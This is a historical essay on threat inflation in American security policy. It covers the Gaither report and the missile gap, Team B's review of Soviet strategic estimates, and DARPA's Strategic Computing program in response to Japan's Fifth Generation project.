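Eisenhower was less alarmed than most. His staff secretary's *Memorandum of a Conference With the President* (Goodpaster, 1957) records him saying, at a meeting with scientists on October 29, that it would be interesting to see how soon the Soviets could get from a first test to "a true operational capability". He was right to ask, because the panel's warning for 1959 depended on the answer.

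Gaither and several colleagues previewed the report for Eisenhower on November 4. He replied that American forces were stronger than they had indicated. The United States had bases all around the Soviet Union, so it could disperse its planes widely and attack from many directions. He expected bombers to remain the main weapon for the next five years and thought the truly critical period was about five years away. He gave shelters a low priority. He did not see how the country could survive as an organized society if half of its industry and cities were gone.

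He was also wary of how the program would have to be sold to the public. He told the group that democracies apparently made such efforts only in a crisis, and that he did not think government by crisis was right. Americans would carry a heavy load for a couple of years, he said, but he wanted steady improvement that they could sustain until the Soviet Union changed from within. When the group discussed rivalry among the armed services, he mentioned proposals for "a Manhattan project for missiles". Advisers had twice told him that missile development was so embedded in the services that removing it would only cause delay.

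The full Council heard the report three days later. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles attacked the shelter program, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). If Americans built shelters and the British and French could not, he said, the United States could write off its European allies. He also said that the Soviet Union had made its greatest gains between 1945 and 1950, when American military power was at its peak. The struggle was also economic and political, he argued, and money spent on shelters would not be available for those efforts.

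Eisenhower asked what share of national output the public would accept, and whether the panel meant to bring back economic controls. He remarked that a group in the Kremlin would probably adopt the whole program regardless of its effect on the people, but that his government couldn't. He then thanked the panel warmly, and thought it would be interesting to see how long the morning's business stayed secret.

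Afterwards a smaller group went to Eisenhower's office, where Sprague gave him information that he considered too sensitive for the larger meeting. In September Sprague had visited SAC's headquarters in Omaha and studied a map showing how long the planes at each base had taken to get off the ground in a recent exercise. He concluded that with only radar warning, none of them could have escaped in time. In the more cautious official summary of his briefing, a "relatively small number" of planes could have. Sprague remembered a silence so uncomfortable that he began to sweat, while the note-taker recorded a question from Dulles and the president's thanks.

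### The leak

Eisenhower soon had the result of his test. The New York Herald Tribune had part of the story by November 23, and within days the White House confirmed that the group existed, as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Attack Defences* reported. On December 20 Chalmers Roberts published a long account of the top secret report's findings in the Washington Post. Senator Joseph Clark told the Senate that he and many other members knew the account to be accurate.

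Sprague blamed Foster and Nitze for the leak. He said that they expected the president to ignore the main recommendations, and that Foster therefore invited sympathizers to dinner at his home to see what they could do. Halperin found that the leaks apparently came from both the panel and the administration. Not all the members took part. Gaither told reporters that such reports were never made public, and Sprague thought a president who couldn't rely on confidential advice would stop asking for it. Sprague also believed the leak delayed some of the measures the panel wanted.

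Legislators and newspapers demanded the text, and Eisenhower refused. The secrecy did not protect him much, because readers knew the conclusions but could not examine the evidence, and he could not say in public that American planes were photographing the Soviet Union. The text stayed secret until January 1973, when the New York Times won its release on appeal. John Eisenhower, the president's son, chaired the board that overruled the National Security Council on the release, according to *Secret 1957 Study Released by U.S.* (Gwertzman, 1973).

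Secrecy also left room for mistakes. The columnist Arthur Krock inferred from what he had heard that the panel had recommended a first strike, and had to withdraw the claim two days later. In March 1958 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, still complained to Eisenhower that the American press was discussing a secret proposal for "preventive war", though the panel had made no such proposal. But Sprague claimed in 1986 that General Curtis LeMay, the officer most closely associated with SAC, had told him in Omaha that if he saw Soviet planes massing he would destroy them before they took off. According to Sprague, LeMay admitted that this wasn't national policy and called it his own. Wiesner, who was also on the trip, remembered a milder remark about giving the president the chance to change his mind.

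### What the government funded

Historians disagree about how much the report accomplished. The Joint Committee on Defense Production wrote in 1976 that the Eisenhower administration had neither endorsed nor carried out the recommendations, and that apart from a slight increase in defense spending they had no immediate effect on strategic programs or civil defense. The publisher's description of *The Gaither Committee, Eisenhower, and the Cold War* (Snead, 1998) credits the recommendations with increases in defense spending and the nuclear arsenal, and presents the report as a blueprint for waging the Cold War.

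The record supports parts of both views. Eisenhower had every recommendation assigned to a department for comment, and in January 1958 the National Security Council ordered further reports on air defense, retaliatory forces and shelters. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 351st Meeting of the National Security Council* shows that the civil defense agency, whose program was at stake, backed the shelters. Killian, by then the president's science adviser, asked the Council whether the panel's conclusion about the bombers was valid and, if so, what more the country should do. Congress never paid for a national shelter program, but the government adopted some of the panel's ideas on management when it reorganized the Defense Department in 1958.

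The bombers got the quickest response. Sprague recalled that within a week SAC had a third of its planes in the air around the clock, but that can't be right, because the U.S. Air Force's *Vulnerability of SAC Bombers in Early 1960's* (1959) describes the service as still testing an airborne alert fifteen months later. By then, though, it was keeping bombers on alert on the ground and spreading them among more bases. Sprague also remembered that every Council meeting on continental defense began with the number of bombers that could take off in time, and that the number rose steadily.

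Halperin points out that Eisenhower's generals had been discussing most of these ideas before the panel met, so the report was not solely responsible for them. It probably made the problem harder to ignore. Halperin compares it with NSC 68, which also called for a big increase in spending without regard to the president's budget. Truman accepted NSC 68 only after the Korean War broke out, and the government then used it as a ready-made justification for the spending. Sputnik might have led to the adoption of the Gaither report in the same way if Eisenhower had wanted to spend more.

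Sputnik was a weaker shock than a war, and the president was a five-star general whom the public trusted on defense. The journalist Samuel Lubell toured the country soon after the second Sputnik, in November, and found people mostly repeating Eisenhower's explanations rather than the criticisms in newspaper editorials.

More of the panel's recommendations were adopted after Eisenhower left office. John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in the 1960 election, in which he defeated Eisenhower's vice president, Richard Nixon. Gwertzman judged that the report had by then contributed to the impression of a gap. Kennedy's administration won more money for a range of strategic weapons, including many that the panel had wanted to expand. It failed to win large appropriations for shelters, and it did not hurry to build missile defenses. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defenses,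 and the United States closed its only site in 1976.

### How the gap disappeared

The forecasts look very different beside what the government later concluded:

| Who and when | Forecast or finding |
|---|---|
| National Security Council, 1954 | Soviet ICBMs in service by about 1963, or 1960 at the earliest |
| Eisenhower, November 4, 1957 | Bombers still the main weapon for five years, with the critical period around 1962 |
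| Gaither panel, November 7, 1957 | A significant Soviet ICBM force probably by 1959, which could leave American bombers almost completely vulnerable |
| Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976, on what the Kennedy administration had to admit | No missile gap ever existed, and the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a dozen working ICBMs in 1957 |

Between 1954 and 1957 the likely date had moved up by about four years. One reason was that the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957, before it launched Sputnik. The test showed that Soviet engineers could make such a missile, and forecasters could then estimate how many the factories could produce if Moscow gave them priority. But forecasting a large force by 1959 or 1960 also meant assuming that Moscow would build as many as it could as soon as it could, and nobody had good evidence for that. The Joint Committee on Defense Production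 blamed "unduly alarmist views" of what the Soviet Union had and straight-line projections of its "spectacular progress".

The Soviet government built very few of its first ICBMs. The missile was a huge rocket that ran on liquid oxygen and took hours to prepare for launch, which was reason enough to wait for a better one. Sprague instead thought the Soviets knew that the U-2 was photographing missiles exposed on the surface, and stopped for about two years until they could put them underground. If so, the forecast was wrong partly because of the flights meant to check it. But his only evidence was that the Soviets knew about the flights and were "intelligent people".

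U-2 photographs had not shown the expected missiles, but the planes could cover only part of the Soviet Union, and their flights over it ended after a missile shot one down in May 1960. Believers in the gap could still argue that the missiles were somewhere else. Reconnaissance satellites could photograph far more territory, and by 1961 they had found only a handful of launchers. The warning was refuted more clearly than most wrong warnings are, but this required photographs of nearly everywhere the missiles could have been and came after the 1960 presidential election.

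Sprague still defended the report in 1986. He said the panel had cared less about the exact number of missiles than about total Soviet military effort, and that its forecast of a rough balance by 1972 had proved very accurate. This defense is weaker than it sounds because the forecast assumed that American spending would stay flat, and Kennedy raised it. The report's prediction about ICBMs for 1959 was also quite definite, and it was wrong.

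### The bombers and the arms race

Defenders of the panel have a better case on the bombers. The panel claimed that SAC could not get its planes off the ground in time. This concerned American forces, so anyone with access could check it, and the people in charge agreed. Sprague described a lunch on November 6 at which the secretary of the Air Force said that at least 168 bombers would survive a surprise attack. Sprague replied that they would have escaped without full crews, enough fuel or any weapons, and LeMay said that Sprague was right. Eisenhower also accepted the advice to disperse the planes, and complained that the dispersal was going slowly.

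This part of the warning did not depend on Soviet missiles, because Soviet bombers could have made the attack, though with difficulty. The panel noted that the Soviet Union had few long-range jets and apparently no way to refuel its many medium-range ones in the air, so Sprague's scenario assumed that their crews would fly one way and land in Canada or Mexico. American bombers were more vulnerable than they should have been, but the Soviet Union was poorly placed to attack them. Putting crews on alert was cheap compared with 600 missiles, and it would have been worth doing whether or not the missile gap was real.

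The Joint Committee on Defense Production made a more serious charge, that the buildup the panel had wanted led to "a dynamic arms competition" instead of stability. The committee wrote that each side's fear of the other gaining a clear lead worked like a ratchet, and both sought safety in ever more destructive arsenals. On this view, the missile gap may have been imaginary, but it still set off a security dilemma because Soviet leaders had to respond to the missiles Kennedy ordered.

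Sprague and his colleagues, however, believed that Soviet military spending had risen every year since the late 1940s, well before the American missile buildup. A government already expanding its forces might have built hundreds of ICBMs anyway, once it had a missile worth building in large numbers. The order of events fits both this account and the view that the Soviets were responding to the American buildup. Choosing between them would require evidence of whether Soviet leaders discussed American numbers when they decided how many missiles to build.

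The committee was also a little unfair in writing that the panel had "entirely neglected" the potential of arms control. The panel did not propose limiting missile defenses, which the committee had in mind. But it ended its timetable by stressing the importance of continuing to seek a dependable agreement to limit armaments, and it suggested that the months before the Soviet ICBMs arrived might be the best time to negotiate.

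By the time the committee published these criticisms in April 1976, officials and outside analysts were again predicting Soviet nuclear superiority, and some critics argued that the official estimates of Soviet strength were too low.

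## Team B and the Soviet buildup, 1974 to 1989

One of those critics was Albert Wohlstetter, whose work at RAND had turned the Gaither panel's attention from shelters to bombers. In 1974 he published evidence that the intelligence agencies had persistently underestimated Soviet nuclear strength. He argued that Americans assumed the opposite because they remembered the missile gap. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes, who soon led the best-known outside review of the agencies, describes the argument in *Team B* (1986).

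The agencies published their forecasts, for a small circle of officials, in National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), their agreed written judgments. For the 1960s the forecasts bear Wohlstetter out. Raymond Garthoff, a former CIA analyst who later helped negotiate arms limits with Moscow, compares them with the number of ICBM launchers the Soviet Union actually had (Garthoff, in *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, gives many more):

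| Year of estimate | Forecast of Soviet ICBM launchers | Actual number |
|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 400 to 700 by 1969 | 858 |
| 1964 | 400 to 700 by mid-1970 | 1,371 |
| 1965 | 500 to 1,000 by mid-1975 | 1,601 |
| 1966 | 800 to 1,200 by mid-1976 | 1,601 |

Even the high end of the forecast range was too low every time. In 1964 Air Force intelligence, usually the most alarmed of the agencies, dissented and forecast only 600 to 900.

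The analysts of the 1960s made the opposite mistake to the Gaither panel, which had assumed that Moscow would build every missile it could. The analysts assumed that it would stop once it had "a satisfactory deterrent", which a few hundred well-protected missiles could provide. Garthoff finds this hard to understand, since the United States also wanted a deterrent and had decided on more than 1,000 missiles. Well before Wohlstetter wrote, the Johnson administration had begun to doubt the estimates. According to the Wilson Center, these doubts began in the mid-1960s, partly because the Soviet arsenal was growing unexpectedly.

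### How far the undercount went

Wohlstetter's figures also mattered to the debate over who was driving the arms race. If American officials had kept underestimating Soviet forces, their exaggerated fears are hard to blame for the race. National Institute for Public Policy (2021) describes its study as an update of his work and uses it to attack the "action-reaction" account, which holds that American weapons programs are unnecessary and provoke Soviet ones.

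The analysts undercounted only one weapon, over one decade, and only in the later years of each forecast. Their near-term forecasts were mostly accurate, though Senator Malcolm Wallop, who sided with the critics, remarked that these could hardly help being correct. The analysts also overestimated at times. In the late 1960s they thought the Soviet Union might deploy up to 7,000 anti-missile launchers, but it later agreed to a limit of 100.

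Launchers were also becoming a poor measure of strength. The United States added 1,060 long-range missiles and bombers between 1963 and 1967, and the Soviet Union added 1,050 in the next five years. By then the United States had stopped adding launchers and was putting several warheads on each missile, each aimed at a different target. In 1980 the United States still led by 9,200 warheads to 6,000.

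A 1972 agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) froze the number of missile launchers, so by 1974 the error Wohlstetter had found could no longer recur in the same form. Anyone who raised the new forecasts to correct for it was likely to overshoot.

### Three outside panels

Wohlstetter's article impressed the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of executives, scientists and former officials who reviewed intelligence work for the president. Its members included Edwin Land, who had proposed the high-altitude spy plane in the 1950s, and Edward Teller. The board was also troubled by the CIA's new estimate that the Soviet Union spent 11 to 13% of its national output on defense, about double the earlier figure. Pipes writes that this made the threat seem much greater. The new estimate could equally mean that the Soviet economy had a weakness, because the same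 weapons cost it more than anyone had thought.

In August 1975 the board's chairman, Admiral George Anderson, proposed to President Gerald Ford that outsiders compete with the agencies, using the same secret files. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), William Colby, the director of central intelligence, resisted with the unanimous support of the agency chiefs and suggested that the board first examine an estimate then in preparation. The board found weaknesses in that estimate and repeated its proposal in April 1976.

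By then Colby had also ordered a review of the CIA's record. Lionel Olmer, the board's executive secretary, later said the review was so damning that Colby's successor, the future president George Bush, had to accept the exercise. Bush agreed, and the two sides settled the rules by June.

The "A Team" was the usual group of analysts from the CIA, the State Department and the armed services, who were already drafting that year's estimate. Three "B Teams" studied Soviet air defenses, the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Soviet strategic objectives. The Senate committee thought the two technical panels were constructive and involved real give and take. The panel on strategic objectives became so notorious that "Team B" usually refers to it alone.

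The CIA chose Pipes to lead the third panel after Secretary of State Henry Kissinger refused to release one candidate and another declined. Pipes, who was in London that summer researching the Russian Civil War, hesitated because he knew little about missile engineering. He took two generals from the CIA's list of possible members, which was mostly officers and defense scientists, and chose the other seven members himself, with Bush's approval.

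Team B's members included Daniel Graham, a general who had just retired as head of the Pentagon's intelligence agency; Paul Wolfowitz, a young arms control official; and Paul Nitze, who had worked on the Gaither report and drafted NSC 68. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) shows that Pipes was already hoping to recruit Nitze when the group first met on August 18.

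Most of Team B's members already believed that the official estimates were too mild. The Senate committee concluded that the choice of members had predetermined the outcome. Senator Gary Hart called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan answered that choosing members with that view was the point of the exercise. If someone had run such an exercise in 1962, he wrote, it would have made sense to pick analysts who had been skeptical of the missile gap.

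Moynihan's defense works for a debate in which each side argues its case and somebody else judges. Pipes had asked whether he was to be a judge or an advocate, and officials told him to make as strong a case as he could if he disagreed with the estimate. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the task in its introduction as finding out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the agencies thought. The result was therefore one side's case rather than a balanced judgment, and nobody asked a third panel to find out whether a good case could be made that Soviet aims were less ambitious.

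### Reading aims from doctrine

Pipes began with the sound point that analysts cannot infer a country's intentions from its weapons alone and need some view of its motives. He accused the CIA of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that the Soviets wanted what Americans would have wanted in their place.

American policy then rested on mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither side will attack if the other can absorb the blow and still destroy the attacker. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary for most of the 1960s, had said that after a surprise attack the United States should still be able to kill between a fifth and a third of the Soviet population and destroy between half and three-quarters of Soviet industry. An analyst who accepts this reasoning sees little use for weapons beyond that level and will look for a harmless explanation if the Soviets build them.

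Team B looked for the Soviet view of nuclear weapons in articles by Soviet officers. Pipes took the articles as official because censors controlled everything the officers published. They described nuclear weapons as a means of winning a war and paid almost no attention to mutual destruction. Soviet programs seemed to fit this view, since Moscow was building air defenses, shelters, and large missiles with several accurate warheads each. Team B concluded that the Soviet leaders sought superiority and "may well expect to achieve" it within ten years, enough of it to challenge vital Western interests directly.

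Pipes's argument is weakest where it infers the political leaders' views from the officers' writings. Officers in any army write about how to win, because that is their job. Pipes himself quoted a Soviet general who wrote that military strategy was wholly dependent on policy. If that was so, a military journal could show how the army planned to fight without showing whether the leadership thought a nuclear war was winnable.

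CIA analysts had already studied secret issues of the Soviet journal *Military Thought* in 1961, supplied by a spy in Moscow, Colonel Oleg Penkovsky. They found Soviet officers arguing over whether a nuclear war would be long or short, and concluded that the Soviet leaders did not regard general war as desirable.

Team B also asserted that nothing in Soviet writings or actions showed that Soviet leaders had accepted mutual destruction or its implications, a claim Garthoff calls "demonstrably untrue". Team B further argued that the Soviet buildup exceeded any requirement for mutual deterrence. Garthoff points out that the United States would fail the same test, because it had the same stated aim and a larger arsenal.

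In January 1977 Bush sent officials a separate estimate of Soviet aims. He acknowledged in the cover note, *Memorandum From the Director of Central Intelligence (Bush)*, that "very little hard evidence is available" on what the Soviets wanted from their strategic forces. The estimate laid out two lines of argument, with no conclusion about which was right.

### The submarine detector nobody found

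Missile submarines were the hardest part of the American deterrent to attack because they were so difficult to find. Navies hunt submarines mainly by listening for them. A nonacoustic method would detect something other than sound, such as the disturbance a hull leaves in the water, and a good one might have exposed the whole American missile submarine fleet.

American intelligence had no information that the Soviet Union was developing such a method. Garthoff reports that Team B found this ominous. Its reasoning seems to have been that a country bent on winning a nuclear war would surely want the weapon, so if no program was visible, the Soviets must be hiding one.

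Finding no evidence of a secret program cannot raise the probability that one exists, whatever the starting estimate. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 40% chance of a secret program, and that such a program would escape detection half the time. There is then a 20% chance that a program exists and goes undetected, and a 60% chance that there is no program to detect. An analyst who finds nothing should therefore lower the chance of a program to 20 out of 80, or 25%. If Soviet secrecy were perfect, the figure would stay at 40%.

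Team B found an absence of evidence sinister because it already held the belief about Soviet aims that it was supposed to be testing. Kaufmann counts this kind of circular reasoning as a mark of threat inflation. Silence can be suspicious when a country that has been publishing openly on a subject abruptly stops, but Team B had no such change in the evidence.

Pipes later reasoned in a similar way about Soviet doctrine. Howard Stoertz, who had run the official estimate in 1976, wrote to *Commentary* magazine ten years later that Soviet behavior since 1977 cast doubt on Pipes's views. Pipes replied that Soviet boasts about winning a nuclear war had become muted largely because the publicity about Team B had shown Soviet leaders how much harm the boasts did them. Since he had earlier taken the boasts as evidence that the Soviets aimed to win such a war, it is hard to see what they could have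 published that would have counted against him.

### The leaks and the revised estimate

The two sides exchanged drafts in late October and met at CIA headquarters on November 5, 1976. The agency sent young analysts, some barely out of graduate school, to face generals, professors and former senior officials. Pipes recalled that one of them sat open-mouthed, unable to answer a question. The Senate committee agreed that the agencies had "needlessly allowed analytic mismatches". That finding helps explain which side debated better but is very little evidence about Soviet missiles.

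The Boston Globe had described Team B's work on October 20, before the exchange of drafts. On December 26 the New York Times reported on its front page that a new CIA estimate found the Soviet Union seeking superiority. Pipes had given the reporter a hurried interview after a CIA official encouraged him to. He said he never learned who had talked first, and the Senate committee could not find out either. As with the Gaither report, the public got the conclusion without the evidence, and Team B's text was still secret when Pipes wrote his defense of it in 1986.

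How much the official estimate changed is still in dispute. Pipes wrote that the CIA drastically revised its draft until it agreed with Team B on all essential points. Stoertz said that each year's estimate had shown more concern because evidence of Soviet programs was mounting. He said the drafters accepted some of the B Teams' points and rejected others, "some of which were quite extreme".

The texts support Stoertz. In 1974 the CIA's drafters had already asked whether Moscow wanted superiority, and doubted that it had decided. The armed services dissented that year in terms close to those Team B later used. In 1976 the drafters made a modest shift, writing that Soviet leaders hoped their forces would give them more latitude abroad. Garthoff, who had access to the declassified records, concludes that Team B made some of the CIA's wording more cautious and encouraged the military dissenters,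 but did little else. By March 1980 the CIA's text again described approximate parity. The Senate committee flatly rejected a press report that Team B had turned the estimate around by 180 degrees.

*The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a draft memorandum in the CIA's files, discusses whether to revere the Team B report, discard it or treat it as "a useful but unsteady step in the right direction". Stoertz came close to the last view. He gave the B Teams some credit for the greater attention to Soviet doctrine in later estimates and for the wider use of outside consultants, although these consultants served as advisers and held more varied opinions.

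### The Committee on the Present Danger

Team B had much more influence outside the agencies, a good deal of it through a private group called the Committee on the Present Danger. Nitze and other prominent figures from both parties founded the committee in the summer of 1976 and waited until after the presidential election to announce it. It warned that American military strength was declining, held press conferences, commissioned polls and campaigned against SALT II, the next arms treaty. Pipes joined its executive committee early in 1977 and wrote two of its main statements. He acknowledged that the press attention to Team B helped the group find an audience.

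Moynihan wrote in February 1978 that Team B's view had moved "from heresy to respectability, if not orthodoxy", and government policy soon followed. Jimmy Carter had entered office promising to cut $5 billion from the defense budget, but in 1980 he approved PD 59, a directive that prepared for a long nuclear war and aimed American missiles mainly at Soviet leaders and forces. Carter signed SALT II, but the United States never ratified it. Ronald Reagan, a member of the Committee on the Present Danger, gave high posts to nearly thirty other members in the first weeks of his presidency. He also put Pipes on the staff of the National Security Council and began a large military buildup.

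Much of this would probably have happened without Team B. The Soviet Union was adding weapons. Pavel Podvig's article *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) puts the growth of its ICBM force at about 500 warheads a year from the mid-1970s, and notes that some intelligence projections had the force reaching 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. Soviet missile tests in late 1977 and early 1978 went better than American analysts had expected. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, which drew attention to the Soviet threat independently of any panel. Carter's officials were already warning that the United States was spending too little on defense, and PD 59 grew out of studies that his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, had ordered.

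Pipes thought the panel had mainly expressed doubts already spreading among political and military experts. When he arrived at the White House in 1981, he asked what the CIA had done with the report, but the new administration did not pursue the question.

Anne Cahn and John Prados asked whether the outsiders had contributed to the buildup in *Team B: The Trillion Dollar Experiment*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1993. The Senate reprinted the article that June in the record of a hearing on nuclear weapons (U.S. Senate, 1993). The sequence of events doesn't support the title's suggestion that Team B was responsible for the whole buildup. Team B did supply a respectable argument for it, and several of its members later made that argument in office. Cahn later wrote a full history, *Killing Detente*, which Garthoff recommends as an excellent review of the episode.

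### Checking the claims

The Senate committee declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union, and Wallop complained that nobody can assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is accurate. He had a point. By the late 1980s much of the answer was in, and it went against Team B. Several of its claims about weapons are easy to compare with what happened:

| Team B's claim or concern in 1976 | What happened |
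|---|---|
| About 500 Backfire bombers by 1984 | 235 |
| A mobile system for shooting down missiles | The Soviet Union never fielded one |
| The mobile SS-16 ICBM might become a large program | The Soviet Union deployed none |
| Moscow might convert its medium-range SS-20 missiles into ICBMs | It converted none |

Team B also overestimated the range of the Backfire bomber. The range mattered because the Air Force argued that the plane could reach the United States, while the CIA thought the Soviets meant it for targets in Europe and Asia, where they eventually stationed it.

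The most consequential claim concerned missile accuracy. The United States kept 1,000 Minuteman ICBMs in underground silos, and only a warhead that lands very close can destroy a silo. If half of all warheads land within a distance *c* of the target, the chance that one lands farther away than *r* is roughly one-half raised to the power (*r*/*c*)². Suppose a warhead must land within 300 meters to destroy a silo, and two are aimed at each silo. If half of all warheads land within 200 meters, each has about a 79% chance of success, and about 44 Minutemen survive, ignoring misfires. If half land only within 300 meters, the chance drops to 50% and 250 Minutemen survive. Modestly overestimating accuracy can therefore make a damaging attack look like a disarming one.

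Team B overestimated the accuracy of the two main Soviet ICBMs. The official estimates of their accuracy were too low early in the decade and too high from 1977 to 1980. Garthoff attributes the official overestimate to the Soviet tests, not to Team B's arguments. In 1978 the analysts predicted that the Minuteman force would be vulnerable by 1980 or 1981, and politicians began to speak of a "window of vulnerability" in which Moscow might be tempted to strike.

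In 1983 another panel, a presidential commission under General Brent Scowcroft, helped to weaken the case for a "window of vulnerability." It still used the alarming figures, but it pointed out that American bombers and submarines would survive even if the Minuteman missiles did not. Analysts then lowered their estimates of Soviet missile accuracy and moved the expected date of danger to the early 1990s. Podvig concludes in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* that the window never existed.

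Team B described an intense buildup and saw no sign that civilian economic needs were holding back Soviet strategic forces, or would do so in the foreseeable future. The CIA believed for years that Soviet defense spending was rising by 4 to 5% a year. In an April 1981 survey, reprinted in the documents accompanying the CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, its analysts projected growth of up to 4% a year through the 1980s.

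In 1982 CIA analysts concluded that Soviet military spending had grown by only about 2% a year since 1976, not the 4.5% estimated earlier, and that spending on new weapons had hardly grown. Over six years, the lower rate amounts to total growth of about 13%, compared with 30% at the higher rate. Soviet leaders had slowed their military spending at about the time Team B was describing it as unrestrained. The CIA quietly told Congress in 1983. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger, who had been using the higher figures to argue for a bigger budget, stopped mentioning the subject.

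The official estimates were also wrong. A CIA review completed in April 1989, which Garthoff summarizes, found that the agency's forecasts of Soviet long-range forces had overstated the pace of modernization every year from 1974 to 1986. Of 17 new or improved weapons, analysts expected 10 to enter service earlier than they did and only one later. In 1975 they forecast that Moscow would replace 94% of its old heavy bombers within ten years, but it replaced about 15%. From 1978 to 1985 even the low end of their range for warheads was above the real number. The underestimates that Wohlstetter had identified ended just as critics were convincing others that they were permanent.

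Nobody can check Team B's claim about Soviet aims in the same way. Garthoff admits that the debate cannot be fully resolved, but he has seen no evidence that Soviet leaders ever believed they could fight and win a nuclear war. In 1981 Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert for a surprise American nuclear attack and maintained it through much of the decade. Soviet leaders would have had less reason to order the alert if they had thought they were ahead. In 1990, shortly before it collapsed, the Soviet Union came closest to matching the American total of long-range warheads, with 10,700 to the Americans' 12,700.

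## The computing and chip rivalry with Japan, 1982 to 1996

While former members of Team B were helping to run a military buildup against the Soviet Union, Congress was also starting to worry about Japan, an ally with no nuclear weapons. Lawmakers feared that Japanese companies would take over computing as they had taken over consumer electronics, and that American weapons would then depend on them.

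The Japanese government announced its Fifth Generation computer project in the fall of 1981 and started work in 1982. The project was scheduled to take ten years. Engineers distinguished the four earlier generations of computers by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very densely packed chips. The fifth would differ in the kind of work it did. A programmer would give the machine facts and rules, many processors would work out together what followed from them, and people would be able to talk to it in ordinary language. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, saw national pride in the project. His *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983) described it as an attempt by Japan to stop copying foreign science and produce its own share.

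In the book he was reviewing, *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck took a more alarming view. After visiting Japan, they argued that the Japanese were about to take a commanding lead in AI, which Americans had invented. Feigenbaum told a House committee that reasoning machines were "the manifest destiny of computing". He suggested that the United States could answer Japan's powerful Ministry of International Trade and Industry with the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon and had long funded his own work. According to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), other computer scientists called him Chicken Little, but Congress believed him.

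### An enemy for the budget request

In September 1982 Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, proposed spending between $648 million and $730 million over six years on chips, faster computers and AI. He wrote that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on the AI part. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade, and Kahn called AI "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". By May 1983 he had redrafted the proposal to present the Soviet Union, rather than Japan, as the main rival.

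Competition with Japan was a more effective argument in Congress. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior aide on the House Armed Services Committee, complained to DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start the program, and Battista urged him to spend much more.

Cooper and Kahn did not think the threat was serious. They and others had gone to Japan to look at the project and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and had chosen the wrong approach. Roland and Shiman quote Cooper as later admitting, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies". He said he had used the argument unabashedly in private talks with members of Congress, and had made the trip to collect material for it. Vannevar Bush had at least admitted that his estimate of a German lead was a guess. Cooper's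 argument was a clear case of threat inflation, because he did not believe the claim he was passing on.

President Reagan signed the funding into law on December 8, 1983. By then Cooper had pushed Kahn's plan toward products that generals and legislators could picture. The Army would get a vehicle that could drive itself 50 kilometers cross-country, at up to 60 kilometers an hour, and report what it detected. The Air Force would get an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system that suggested battle plans.

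The vehicle needed an expert system, a program that applies hand-written if-then rules, with about 6,500 rules running at 7,000 rules a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and ran 50 to 100 a second. To recognize roads and obstacles, the vehicle's computer also had to be hundreds or thousands of times faster than ordinary machines of the day, yet take up no more than 15 cubic feet.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, a standing committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, examined the military uses of these technologies, but it had little chance of changing the decision. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg chaired it, Cooper paid for the study out of DARPA's budget, and a DARPA program manager served as executive secretary. Board minutes show members agreeing that their recommendations should stand on their own merit. The task force's report, *Military Applications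 of New-Generation Computing Technologies*, is dated December 8, 1984, a year to the day after Reagan's signature.

It endorsed the program, with two dissenters. Robert Everett, the president of the MITRE Corporation, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's most important line of computers, thought the plan favored "the glamorous and speculative at the expense of the doable". In an appendix, he recommended putting the effort into powerful small computers, which the commercial market was already improving quickly.

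### What the two programs delivered

Strategic Computing cost $1,000,417,775.68, according to DARPA's accounts. The program did not produce thinking machines. DARPA canceled both the vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University kept building self-driving vehicles. Machine vision and expert systems, which had looked the most promising, were the biggest disappointments.

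Other parts did well. The Navy received and used two planning systems, and the work on speech recognition and language met or exceeded its targets. Roland and Shiman report, only as hearsay, that a program for planning military shipments saved enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI under Strategic Computing. DARPA also showed that computers with thousands of processors could work. Thinking Machines, the best-known company to build them with DARPA's support, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

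The Fifth Generation project did not put Japan ahead either. Roland and Shiman conclude that it contributed significantly to Japan's computing base, but that the American lead in AI and software grew over the decade. They attribute the growing lead only partly to Strategic Computing, and also credit the chip and computer companies, Microsoft, and the entertainment industry, which paid for much of the progress in computer graphics.

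The American response can hardly be why Japan never took the lead. The Japanese researchers built parallel machines that ran logic programs, but few customers had any use for them because ordinary computers kept getting faster and cheaper. DARPA had made a similar mistake when it bought its researchers special machines for the AI language LISP just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations. Brooks probably made the best forecast of the episode in his appendix.

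### The task force on chips

There was much better evidence for the worry about chips. In December 1985 the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether American forces were coming to depend on foreign semiconductors. Norman Augustine, the president of the defense contractor Martin Marietta, led the task force, which heard more than fifty presentations in ten months. Its report, *Defense Semiconductor Dependency*, came out in 1987.

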